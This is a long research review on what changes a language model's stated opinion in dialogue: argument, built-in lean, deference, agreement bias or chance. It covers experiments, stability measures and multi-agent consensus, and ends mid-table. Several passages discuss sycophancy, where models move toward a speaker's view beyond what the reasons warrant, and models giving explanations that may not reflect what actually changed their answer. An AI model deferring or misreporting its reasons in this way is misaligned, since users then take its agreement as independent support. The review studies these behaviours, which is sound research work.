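# Persuasion or built-in lean: what changes a language model's opinion in dialogue

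## What would show that an argument changed a model's opinion?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often change the opinions they give during a conversation. A model may change its opinion because the other speaker made a good argument, or for reasons that have little to do with the argument, and the transcript can look much the same either way.

Suppose an experimenter instructs a model to oppose a carbon tax, then has it debate a second model that supports one. After a few rounds, the first model says it supports the tax. It may have been persuaded, or it may have drifted back to the view it would have given if asked about carbon taxes with no instructions. A model's assigned opinion is the position its instructions tell it to take. Its default opinion is the position it states when nobody has assigned it one or argued with it.

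Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, ran 40 debates on climate change between three characters played by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One was a Republican, one was a Democrat, and the third was told only that it was an American. The characters rated how serious a problem climate change is from 0 to 10. The Republican's rating moved a long way towards the other two, while the third character's stayed the same. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a similar climate debate with Meta's Llama 3.2, in which the Republican gradually moved to the neutral position and the others didn't move. In both studies, the Republican heard opposing arguments and also moved towards the model's default view, so either the arguments or the model's built-in lean could explain the change.

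### What a model's opinion is

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next word. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the weights by training the model first to predict a huge body of writing, then to favour the kinds of answer that they or their raters prefer. Neither stage is neutral on every subject, so the trained model has a built-in lean, a tendency to favour one position on a topic whoever is talking to it. Further training can change the lean. Taubenfeld's group trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers written in the role of a Republican. In the debates that followed, all three characters rated climate change as less serious, though their instructions had not changed.

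A model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so an argument can change only the context window, which is the text the model processes before it produces each word, including its instructions and the conversation so far. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023) explains that Llama 2 keeps no memory between turns, so the software adds each message to a log and feeds the whole log back in. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes a model (the weights) from an instance of it (the weights plus a particular text). In that study, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times, and about half the variation in the probabilities they then gave came from which piece of reasoning they had written. An opinion shift, the opinion after a dialogue minus the opinion before, therefore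 belongs to the instance, and a new conversation with an empty log starts again from the model's default opinion.

In this report, a model's "opinion" is the answer it states, usually by choosing an option or a point on a scale. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measure stated beliefs and note that a model's internal state may not match them. How much agreement a model reports can also vary widely while its answers stay mostly the same. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had small committees drawn from the GPT-5.6 family, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debate 50 questions of political and social opinion. When instructed to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies, compared with 9.5 to 19.3 per cent under hostile instructions. Yet in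 over 90 per cent of comparisons, the members ended on the answer they had started with. Qian concludes that none of these measures alone establishes an underlying belief.

Smolin and Wilder are more willing to use the word "belief". They gave each model 16 differently framed questions and decisions about the same case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to such models helps to predict their responses, at least on questions of fact. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. Philosophers have also asked for more than a verbal report. *Superficial Beliefs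 in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Most persuasion experiments measure little more than one answer on a five-point scale, which cannot establish all four.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

To claim that an argument changed an opinion is to claim that, without the argument, the opinion would have been different. Call the speaker who argues the persuader and the model whose opinion is at stake the target. Let Y(m) be the opinion that the target states after message m, averaged over many runs because the output varies by chance. Then

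effect of the argument = Y(argument) − Y(alternative),

where the alternative is a different message, or none, and everything else stays the same. The before-and-after difference is another quantity, Y(argument) minus the opening opinion, and it adds together everything that happened in between.

Suppose the carbon-tax opponent starts at −2 on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support) and finishes at +1, a shift of three points. The experimenter then repeats the debate with neutral filler in place of the persuader's messages. If the target still climbs to +0.5, the persuader's messages account for only half a point of the original shift, but if it stays at −2, they account for all three. The original transcript would be the same in both cases.

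The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing the persuader's message with filler or silence measures its total effect, including any effect of revealing the persuader's stance. Comparing it with a message that states the same position without giving reasons removes the effect of the stance. The strictest comparison is with a message that takes the same stance but gives worse reasons. In the strict sense, persuasion by argument is an opinion shift caused by the reasons or evidence in a message, which the worse message would not cause to the same degree. An experimenter can't run these comparisons on one person, who would remember the first attempt, but can restore a model's conversation log and change a single message.

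Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, did something close to this with five copies of GPT-4o and multiple-choice exam questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy answered again under three separate conditions. When copies were only prompted to reconsider, without seeing the others' answers, 37.0 per cent of answers changed. The figure was 46.9 per cent when they saw the others' answers and 50.6 per cent when they also saw the others' reasoning. Researchers who compared only the answers before and after debate would have found that half changed, and might have attributed all of those changes to the debate. The other copies' messages raised the rate by under 14 percentage points, and the reasoning accounted for fewer than four of those. The exact shares should not carry over to political opinions, since these were factual questions chosen because the copies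 already disagreed on them. They also do not carry over between models, since the rate of change with no message from other copies ranged from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

A model's account of what convinced it is weak evidence about what did. Breum and colleagues had a Llama 2 climate sceptic hear one argument, say whether it was now convinced, and explain why. The explanation always matched the yes or no, but a model can settle on an answer first and then produce an explanation to match. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) interrupted models that had just read other copies' answers and forced them to choose before they wrote any reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, in 65.4 per cent of the cases where debate changed the answer, the model already gave its new answer at that point. When the model reconsidered alone, the figure was 22.3 per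 cent. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, and all the models tested were small.

### The rival causes

At least seven things can move the answer between the first measurement and the last.

- The content of the argument: the target responds to the reasons or evidence.
- Deference, which the literature usually calls sycophancy. The target moves towards a speaker's view further than the support offered for it warrants. Batra and colleagues found that identical text had a different influence when they labelled it as the target's own instead of another speaker's, so more than the content is at work.
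- Built-in lean, which draws the target from its assigned opinion back towards its default.
- Agreement bias, a tendency to answer "agree" to a statement whatever it says. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, saw the open model DolphinMixtral drift towards agreement on some topics both when the statement was positive and when they negated it.
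- Anchoring on the first opinion stated, so that whoever opens the discussion has an advantage.
- Mere exposure to the topic. A long text can shift answers although nobody is trying to persuade. In Geng and colleagues' tests Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its political answers after reading books and other texts, and blanking out the sentences closest to the survey topics did not reliably shrink the shift. The texts did have political slants, so this was not exposure to neutral material.
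- Random variation. The same prompt can yield different answers. Experimenters make this worse when they select questions on which two models disagree, because some of those disagreements were luck and will disappear on a second asking.

In the carbon-tax debate, the persuader's reasons, deference to the persuader and the built-in lean all push the target towards support. Agreement bias does too if the final question is "Do you agree that a carbon tax is a good idea?" A persuader who argues for the target's default opinion is therefore about the least informative one an experimenter could choose. Brockers and colleagues try to separate these effects afterwards by fitting a statistical model to many dialogues.

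### Lean and argument can work together

A lean can be justified. Someone who has read a good deal of climate science should need less convincing that warming is serious than that it is a hoax, and a model whose lean reflects the evidence in its training text is in a similar position. Any reasonable agent weighs a new argument against what it already has grounds to think, and Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how far it should then move. So a model that is more easily persuaded towards its lean than away from it may be treating the evidence properly. But the lean may instead come from the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers, in which case the same pattern has nothing to do with evidence.

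An argument and a built-in lean can also produce a shift together. The carbon-tax opponent might keep its assigned opinion indefinitely if nobody challenged it, but drop it at the first decent objection because the objection gives it an occasion to return to its default. The argument caused that shift by the counterfactual test, yet an equally good argument in the opposite direction might have achieved nothing. How much the persuader matters also seems to depend on the starting point. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that weak models were nearly as effective as a frontier model at moving an assistant that had no opinion to defend, but that changing an opinion it already held took a more capable persuader. An experiment can estimate how much the argument and the lean each contributed for a given model, topic and starting position.

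### Why the cause matters

Social scientists have begun to use conversations between models as cheap simulations of public opinion. When Taubenfeld's group had Republican characters debate only each other, the characters grew more moderate. By contrast, in a study by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, groups of like-minded party supporters in England became more polarised after discussing government policy. A researcher who took the models' shifts for persuasion would wrongly conclude that discussion moderates partisans, when the shifts came from GPT-3.5 itself. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models' judgements also differ from people's on single arguments, and that the gap varies with how an argument is written and which persuasive strategy it uses.

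Developers also have copies of a model debate one another, hoping to get better answers. If three copies agree because they read each other's answers or share a lean, their agreement doesn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, debate made unanimous wrong answers more common by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points than separate reflection did, while accuracy rose only slightly over a simple majority vote of the first answers.

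*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) recorded both humans and models changing stance in conversation, less often as the exchange went on. When a chatbot comes to agree with a user who has argued with it, the user will naturally take that as support for the argument. If the model deferred, its agreement gives the user no new information, and if it returned to its lean, the user credits the argument with a view that came from training. The lean can also influence users without anyone having designed it to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) raises this possibility in a study of spoken conversations, where users' satisfaction could mask the influence on them.

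## What opinion does a model give when nobody argues with it, and how stable is it?

Measuring an opinion shift requires a starting point, but a model's default opinion is less stable than a single answer suggests. A model that answers "support" may answer "oppose" when asked again, or when the options come in another order. Experimenters can measure how often this happens to estimate how much change to expect without a persuader.

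### Ways of asking

The simplest method is forced choice, where the model must pick one of two or more listed positions. The answers are easy to score, but a model with a mixed view still has to take a side. A rating scale allows answers in between. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) took its questions from the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz of 62 political statements with no neutral option, and let models answer with any number from −10 to +10. Free text is closer to how people use chatbots, but a person or, often, another model has to judge what position the text takes.

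An experimenter can also skip the written answer and look at the probabilities behind it. If a model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.30 as its next output and "(B)" 0.10, then its probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

This takes one run instead of asking the same question dozens of times. It also discards the other 0.60, which may have been the start of "I don't take sides on this". Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, used the method in several experiments on models with downloadable weights. To compare those models with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, they counted sampled answers instead, ten per prompt version.

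Some research examines which method works best, but mostly for predicting how people answer surveys. *QSTN* (2025), which describes software for giving questionnaires to models, recommends restricting the output to the permitted answers because that best predicts how human respondents answered. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) likewise has the model play a political scientist predicting someone else's response. A format that predicts voters' answers well may not accurately capture the model's own default opinion.

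*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that had given models the Political Compass Test and found that most had forced the models to choose one of the test's answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also varied with how the prompt forced the choice and with paraphrasing, and changed again when the models could write freely.

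Newer models' measured opinions still depend on how they are asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares 66 models' answers to an abstract Swiss political questionnaire with nine leading models' votes on 48 real Swiss referenda. The questionnaire answers showed the familiar left-of-centre lean, while the referendum votes clustered around the centre. The correlation between a model's position on the questionnaire and the direction of its referendum votes was −0.25, which with so few models is consistent with no relationship. A model may therefore lean left under only one way of asking, so an experimenter testing whether a dialogue returned a model to its default should measure that default with the same question the dialogue ends on.

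### Paraphrase, order and negation

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on questions of fact and questions of opinion. They altered each prompt in ways that kept its meaning and calculated consistency, the share of versions that gave the most common answer. If eight versions out of ten produce "agree", consistency is 0.8. It averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. The two were almost equal when synonyms were swapped in (0.938 for facts, 0.933 for opinions). The gap was larger for paraphrases (0.938 against 0.888) and larger still for changes to spacing and layout (0.873 against 0.743).

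Reordering the options produced by far the lowest scores, 0.485 for facts and 0.328 for opinions. I am somewhat suspicious of these two numbers, because a model that knows the answer to a school science question should mostly find it wherever it appears in the list, and the same models were very consistent under paraphrase. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched substituted labels, such as "1" for "A", back to the original options, but are less explicit about how they matched shuffled options. If they compared letters without undoing the shuffle, a model that always chose the same content would look inconsistent.

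*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in models, reports a much milder result. Reversing the options moved the average score by only about 0.03 points, up for closed questions and down for open ones. Both findings can be right, since individual answers can change in opposite directions without changing the average. Similarly, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that rephrasing the prompt flipped some of the smaller models' votes but left every model's overall political profile intact. This instability matters less for measuring an overall profile than for persuasion experiments, which usually track a model's answer on one topic at a time.

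A model's rating on a five-point scale can change substantially when the prompt changes, even if nobody argues with it. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check in which models rated their support for tweets and news items under two prompts. The second prompt used different wording and reversed the scale. After the researchers corrected for the reversal, the two sets of ratings still differed by an average of 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for news, and about 29 per cent of the tweet ratings moved by two points or more. Many reported opinion shifts are no larger than these average differences. Because the wording and the scale direction changed together, the check can't show which was responsible.

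In the referendum study, the Mistral and Llama models also gave different answers depending on the language of the question, on 42 to 50 per cent of votes.

Negation works differently from paraphrase, because a consistent model should change its answer when the statement reverses. According to the literature review in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), larger models cope better with rewording than smaller ones but remain sensitive to it, especially to edits that reverse the meaning. Experimenters can turn this weakness into a measurement. Suppose a model, on a scale from −2 to +2, gives +2 to "A carbon tax is a good idea" and +1 to "A carbon tax is a bad idea". Then

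opinion = (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5

agreement bias = (2 + 1)/2 = +1.5.

The model looks like a firm supporter if we consider only the positive statement, but its answers to both statements suggest that it barely has a view and tends to say yes. (The calculation assumes that this bias is equally strong for both statements.) Some models tend to say no instead. In the referendum study, two of the nine models voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* attributes this to an aversion to change, but a preference for the word "no" would produce the same votes.

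### Why an average is not enough

Take one model that answers 0 every time on the −2 to +2 scale, and another that answers −2 half the time and +2 the other half. Both average 0, but only one of them is neutral. Entropy captures the difference. It measures how unpredictable the next answer is:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of answer x and the sum runs over all possible answers. The model that always answers 0 has an entropy of 0 bits. The divided model has −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. On a five-point scale the maximum is about 2.3 bits, when every answer is equally likely.

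Suppose both models then hear an argument and end at a steady +2. The average rises by two points in each case. The neutral model has moved every one of its answers, while the divided model has only stopped giving one of the two answers it already gave. It would be odd to call these the same amount of persuasion. Entropy has a blind spot of its own, because it ignores distance: an even split between 0 and +1 also has an entropy of 1 bit. A study should therefore report the whole spread of answers. (Entropy may also help to predict how far an opinion will later move, which comes up with the statistical models below.)

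In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 (at two effort settings) and Mistral's chatbot score 40 actions by recent US presidents over 30 days in September and October 2026. The scale ran from −5 for great long-term harm to the country to +5 for great benefit. For one action, the expansion of parole and asylum admissions, 54 per cent of scores were positive, 29 per cent negative and 17 per cent zero. The entropy over these three outcomes is about 1.4 bits, close to the maximum of 1.6. Part of the spread is disagreement between the chatbots, but a mildly positive average would misdescribe it.

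Many experimenters avoid the spread in answers by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. A model that gives A a probability of 0.51 then answers A as reliably as a model that gives it 0.99. If rewording the question lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, that small change flips the answer every time. Kamal's group used this setting, so we can't tell from their figures whether a changed answer reflects a large shift in probability or a tiny one around 0.5.

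### Answers that change by chance

Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Ask it twice, in two separate conversations, with nothing in between. The chance that the answers differ is

(0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42.

If a model picks answer A with a probability of 0.7 each time it is asked, 42 per cent of its answers will change between two askings with no influence at all. The changes are split evenly between the two directions, so the overall share of A stays at 70 per cent. A researcher who counts changed answers will therefore report a large effect even though the average has not moved. The rate of chance flips falls to 18 per cent at a probability of 0.9 and to about 2 per cent at 0.99.

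Current chatbots are steadier than the example, at least on presidential politics. Vasilyev submitted the same prompt twice in a row, in fresh chats. The two scores for an action had opposite signs in under 1 per cent of cases for the Claude models, 2.3 per cent for Mistral and almost 4 per cent for Gemini. An average of 4 per cent could mean that the chatbot gives every action its usual sign about 98 per cent of the time, or that the sign is random for three of the 40 actions and fixed for the rest. The second possibility matters to anyone choosing debate topics, since they are likely to choose contested ones.

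Rennard's group measured both chance variation and the effect of a debate, which few studies do. They asked each question 20 times, then had a fresh copy of the model read a debate between two other copies and answer again. GPT-4's answers had a standard deviation of 1.36 points on the 21-point scale, and the debates moved them by 2.49. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped in distribution, two single answers from GPT-4 would differ by about 1.5 points by chance alone, so one before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence that a debate had an effect. Averaging over several debates, as they did, reduces the effect of chance. Llama 3.1 70B had a standard deviation of only 0.18 and moved by 3.45, too much to be chance. Qwen2 72B moved by 0.28, well within its standard deviation of 0.89.

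Repeating the same question can miss instability in a model's opinion. Jais, an Arabic-English model, gave identical answers every time when Rennard and colleagues questioned it in Arabic, but paraphrasing moved its rating by an average of 2.19 points. The models tested are all older, and the numbers probably don't carry over to current ones, but newer studies should also compare the effects of repeating and paraphrasing questions.

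To test how stable a model's opinion is, researchers have to repeat the question in a separate conversation. *From Drift to Coherence*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that when models answered the same question many times in one context, their probabilities drifted in the early rounds, even with no persuader present. A reasoner who learns nothing new should not expect its probabilities to move in any particular direction. In most dialogue experiments, the model being persuaded has already given its opinion once in the same conversation, so some of the change may come from its own earlier words.

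Running the control on the same days as the experiment is also safer. On 27 September 2026, Vasilyev's Mistral account moved to a new version of the service, and the main visible sign was a renamed option. The chatbot's confidence dropped by about a point on a five-point scale, and its scores became milder. A researcher who had measured default opinions the week before and held debates the week after would have attributed that change to the debates.

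### Selecting cases makes chance look like influence

Regression to the mean is the tendency for a more ordinary measurement to follow an unusual one. Suppose a model answers 0, +1 or +2 with equal probability, averaging +1. An experimenter who wants committed supporters keeps only the runs that first answered +2. When the question is repeated, those runs will average +1, a full point lower, and the experimenter will mistakenly attribute the drop to whatever happened in between.

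Selecting for disagreement has the same effect. Two models that each answer A with probability 0.7 have the same lean, but they will disagree on 42 per cent of questions by chance. If only those questions are asked again, with no discussion, the model that said B now says A 70 per cent of the time, and the model that said A now says B 30 per cent of the time. On average half of all answers change, and the two models now agree on 58 per cent of the questions, which could be mistaken for the result of a productive debate. In Hao's experiment, the high rate at which GPT-4o changed its exam answers without seeing any others came from questions chosen in this way.

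The remedy is cheap. An experimenter can select the cases on one asking and take the opening opinion from another.

### How much conversation and reading changed answers in one large study

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng et al., November 2025) is probably the most quoted evidence that models' opinions are malleable. In the study, a model answered a question, took part in some activity, and then answered the same question again with the activity still in its context window.

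In the debate condition, two models from different developers argued opposite sides. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds with an assigned technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy or the endorsement of respected figures. Both conditions used moral dilemmas and safety questions (requests that one model would help with and another refused). The other two conditions had no persuader. In one, the model read a long political text, such as Marx's *Capital* or Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, cut to at most 80,000 words. In the other, it researched the same works on the web. The model took sides on 51 policy questions before and after the reading or research.

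| Share of answers that changed (%) | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

GPT-5's figure for reading is uncertain because it is 13.5 per cent in the main results, but the book-by-book results in the appendix average 10.4 per cent. The figures I checked for other models match in both places.

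The study tested persuasion and reading on different questions, so the fivefold difference in the top row can't show that persuasion has a stronger effect on GPT-5. Geng's group told models to write the dilemmas without an obviously correct answer, whereas the policy questions covered matters such as same-sex marriage and vaccination, on which a model may have a firm default.

A more serious problem is that no condition had the models simply answer twice. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, cites statistical significance as evidence that the shifts are "not noise but systematic". But the tests reported for individual models compare the share of changed answers with zero, and a share can't be negative, so chance flips alone will push it above zero. The 0-to-100 agreement scale that the study also used has a similar flaw, because it counts movement away from the opening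 side as positive. A model that answers 40 or 60 at random would show an average "shift" of 10 points in a second asking. (The same summary opens by describing Grok 4 as "trained" on the conservative texts. It only read them.)

For the policy questions, the research condition partly shows how often answers change by chance. GPT-5 changed between zero and two of its 51 answers after researching each work. Unless research steadied it, GPT-5 can't have been changing many of these answers by chance, so most of its change after reading must have another cause. By the same reasoning, chance could explain at most about 11 of Grok 4's 27 points. The direction of the changes is also evidence against chance, because Geng and colleagues found that reading moved stated opinions towards the politics of the text. Grok 4 changed 34 per cent of its answers on average after conservative works and 20 per cent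 after progressive ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that conservative works had more effect because the models started out progressive and had more room to move right.

No such check exists for debate and persuasion, where the numbers are largest. The researchers generated 600 dilemmas and kept 60 on which models took opposing positions. Two models with exactly the same lean, each giving answer A with probability 0.95, would disagree on about 57 of 600 dilemmas by chance, and half of their answers on those would change the next time they were asked. Real models from different developers have different views, so the true contribution of chance is surely smaller. It would be close to nothing if the researchers took a fresh opening opinion after choosing the cases, but they don't report whether they did. I suspect most of GPT-5's 54.7 per cent is a real response to the debate, but the study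 doesn't show how much. It also doesn't separate the effect of argument from the effect of lean. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety questions, and Geng's group think this helped it convince its partner that a request was harmful. If GPT-5 already leaned towards caution, it would have needed less persuading.

One test blanked out the sentences closest to each policy question, up to 200 of them, and another had the model read only those sentences. From these tests, the paper concludes that the general framing of a text matters more than what it contains on the topic. I don't think the results settle this. When Grok 4 read conservative books, the whole text changed 90 per cent of its answers on ten selected topics. Blanking out 200 sentences left that figure unchanged, but reading just 50 of those sentences also changed 90 per cent. This might be simply because long books repeat themselves.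 Each figure also rests on about 30 answers. The reading wasn't entirely passive either, since the prompt asked for a summary that would "fully capture the spirit of the document", which added the model's own sympathetic prose to the context.

### Text that is not trying to persuade

Zheng and colleagues ran the missing comparison in September 2026, with much shorter texts, by giving eight models the same decisions with and without a passage before them. In 24 everyday workplace choices, such as whether to check a delivery once more, the passage described things going either wrong or well. Without a passage, GPT-5.6 Sol made the less cautious choice about half the time. A passage about failures lowered that by 49.9 percentage points, to nearly zero, and one about success raised it by 17.0. Claude Opus 4.7 moved by about 40 points in each direction. These choices had no right answer, and someone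 who has just read about defective deliveries could sensibly decide to check again, so the results show that the models are sensitive to what they read more than that they make mistakes.

The relevant test of opinions gave five open-weight models real Reddit comments on housing, energy and working from home. Replacing a comment on one side with a comment on the other moved the models' preferences by 55.5, 39.9 and 27.8 percentage points respectively. On working from home, even neutral text raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points compared with no text. Using no text as the baseline therefore overstates the effect of comments in favour of remote work and understates the effect of comments in favour of the office. The gap between the two sides is the same with either baseline.

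When the models had to choose between products, the correct answer was the cheapest one that met a list of requirements, and the reviews discussed only irrelevant features such as packaging. Praise for the wrong product made the models 19.2 points more likely to choose it, and criticism of it still made them 17.1 points more likely to do so. This suggests that a message can move a model towards an option just by mentioning it, whatever the message argues.

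In another test, the same five models judged claims about wind energy after reading about unrelated everyday activities. Their acceptance of false claims rose by 14.2 points more than their acceptance of true ones, which was already about 89 per cent and had little room to rise. Warnings helped only partly. A reminder to be objective shrank the gap between opposing Reddit comments by 15 to 20 per cent.

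The models gave most of these answers as a single letter without reasoning first, which is not how people usually use GPT-5.6 or Claude. Reasoning may not make the answers more stable. When Zheng's group turned on reasoning for Qwen3-32B in the workplace choices, the passages affected its choices more. In the reasoning they examined, the model described the passage as weak evidence but still used it.

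## Do models talking to each other drift back to their default view?

When several language models discuss a contested question, their opinions usually end up closer together. They may have persuaded each other, but they would also converge if each returned to the same default opinion, gave way to the last speaker, or compromised whenever they disagreed. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters have varied the group's starting opinions, the wording of the statement under discussion, which model plays each role, and whether the models exchange messages at all.

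### Early simulations

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-Based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early study in which models played different characters and exchanged opinions. *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) reports that the groups tended to agree on the truth about the subject, though a prompt that gave the characters confirmation bias could prevent this. This result can't show whether the models were persuaded or followed their built-in lean, because on a question with a known answer the better arguments and the model's training usually favour the same side.

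Taubenfeld's group tested the cause more directly by retraining Mistral 7B on Republican answers, which made all three characters rate climate change as less serious. This is good evidence that training influences where a debate ends. It doesn't show that the characters moved without being persuaded, because one model played all three, and retraining changed both what they said and how they reacted. A model trained on Republican answers presumably also writes better Republican arguments, so a listener that responded only to arguments might have moved in the same direction. The same problem affects every study in which one model plays the whole group.

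### Starting from opposite majorities

The DeGroot model is a simple mathematical account of how groups reach agreement. Each member repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears, usually including its own. In a connected group everyone ends up at

final opinion = Σ πₖ × (opening opinion of member k),

where the weights πₖ add up to 1 and are larger for more central members. Suppose 16 of 20 equally central members start in favour of something (1) and four start against it (0). They will settle at 0.8. If the majority starts against it instead, they will settle at 0.2. A group with a strong shared lean would end up in much the same place both times.

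*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which exchanged written statements with their neighbours for 80 rounds. Prompts gave each copy an opening stance and told it how heavily to weigh its own previous opinion. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, scored the statements on a scale from 0 to 1. The copies converged, and on bitcoin the standard deviation of their scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. But when their final opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the DeGroot average predicted the right category 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

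In 150 runs on bitcoin and veganism, the researchers started the groups with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. Veganism showed the opposite pattern, with outcomes leaning in favour. If the copies had just deferred to their neighbours, they would have followed the majority on both topics. A general tendency towards positive or negative views would not explain the opposite results either. The remaining explanations are that Gemini has a lean on each topic, or that the arguments on one side are stronger, at least as Gemini writes them. Because Gemini wrote every statement, the experiment can't distinguish between them.

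The DeGroot model did predict how fast the copies would agree. The number of rounds it took for disagreement to halve was close to

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|),

where |λ₂| is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on who listens to whom and how heavily, and is generally smaller in better-connected networks. At 0.8, disagreement halves in about three rounds. So the network seems to have determined how quickly the copies agreed, while the topic and the model largely determined what they agreed on.

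### Agreement without any arguments

A group of models can reach a consensus without exchanging reasons. In the simplest experiments in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), each copy of a model chose one of two options, saw a list of the other copies' choices, and chose again. One task was to choose between the letters O and I. Another was to choose whether a man or a woman, such as John or Jane, should do a given set of jobs, and neither task had a correct answer.

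Okawa explains the results with a formula that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the group's average choice, from −1 if everyone picks one option to +1 if everyone picks the other. In simplified form,

m in the next round = tanh[(c × m + b) / T],

where b is each copy's own bias, c is its conformity multiplied by the number of other copies it sees, and T is the sampling noise, which the experimenter controls through the temperature setting. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1.

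With c = 1, a slight bias of b = 0.1 and T = 0.5, a copy that can't see the others picks the favoured option 60 per cent of the time. Once the copies see each other's choices, the formula gives 77 per cent in the next round, 93 per cent in the one after, and eventually about 99 per cent. At T = 2, with c and b unchanged, the share starts between 52 and 53 per cent and levels off at 55. Conformity can build a majority faster than noise breaks it up only when c/T is above about 1.

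GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 405B behaved much as the formula predicts, amplifying weak biases into near-unanimity at low temperatures but not at high ones. Experimenters who set the temperature close to 0 to get steady answers therefore also make a group more likely to converge on one answer. The balance between bias and conformity differed between models. On the task with names, Okawa estimated the strongest conformity for DeepSeek V3 and slightly negative conformity for the GPT models, so any consensus among GPT copies on that task would have to come mainly from their own bias. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 reached a weaker consensus than groups of identical copies.

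Debates in which models give reasons may work differently. The experiments show only that models can reach full agreement without giving reasons, so agreement at the end of an ordinary debate is weak evidence that the reasons changed any model's opinion.

### What the groups drift towards

Cisneros-Velarde had 18 copies of Llama 3 70B or Mistral 7B discuss how much funding an item should receive. Each copy began with a short statement in favour of full, partial or no funding. Pairs of copies then read each other's opinions and restated their own in free text. The table gives the average final opinions when 16 copies started in favour of full funding, one in favour of partial funding and one in favour of none.

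| Model and item | Full funding (%) | Partial funding (%) | No funding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, "Thing A" | 6.7 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, affordable housing | 14.4 | 84.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3, destructive bombs | 2.2 | 15.0 | 82.8 |
| Mistral, "Thing A" | 0.8 | 3.6 | 95.6 |
| Mistral, affordable housing | 28.9 | 32.2 | 38.9 |
| Mistral, destructive bombs | 4.2 | 10.8 | 85.0 |

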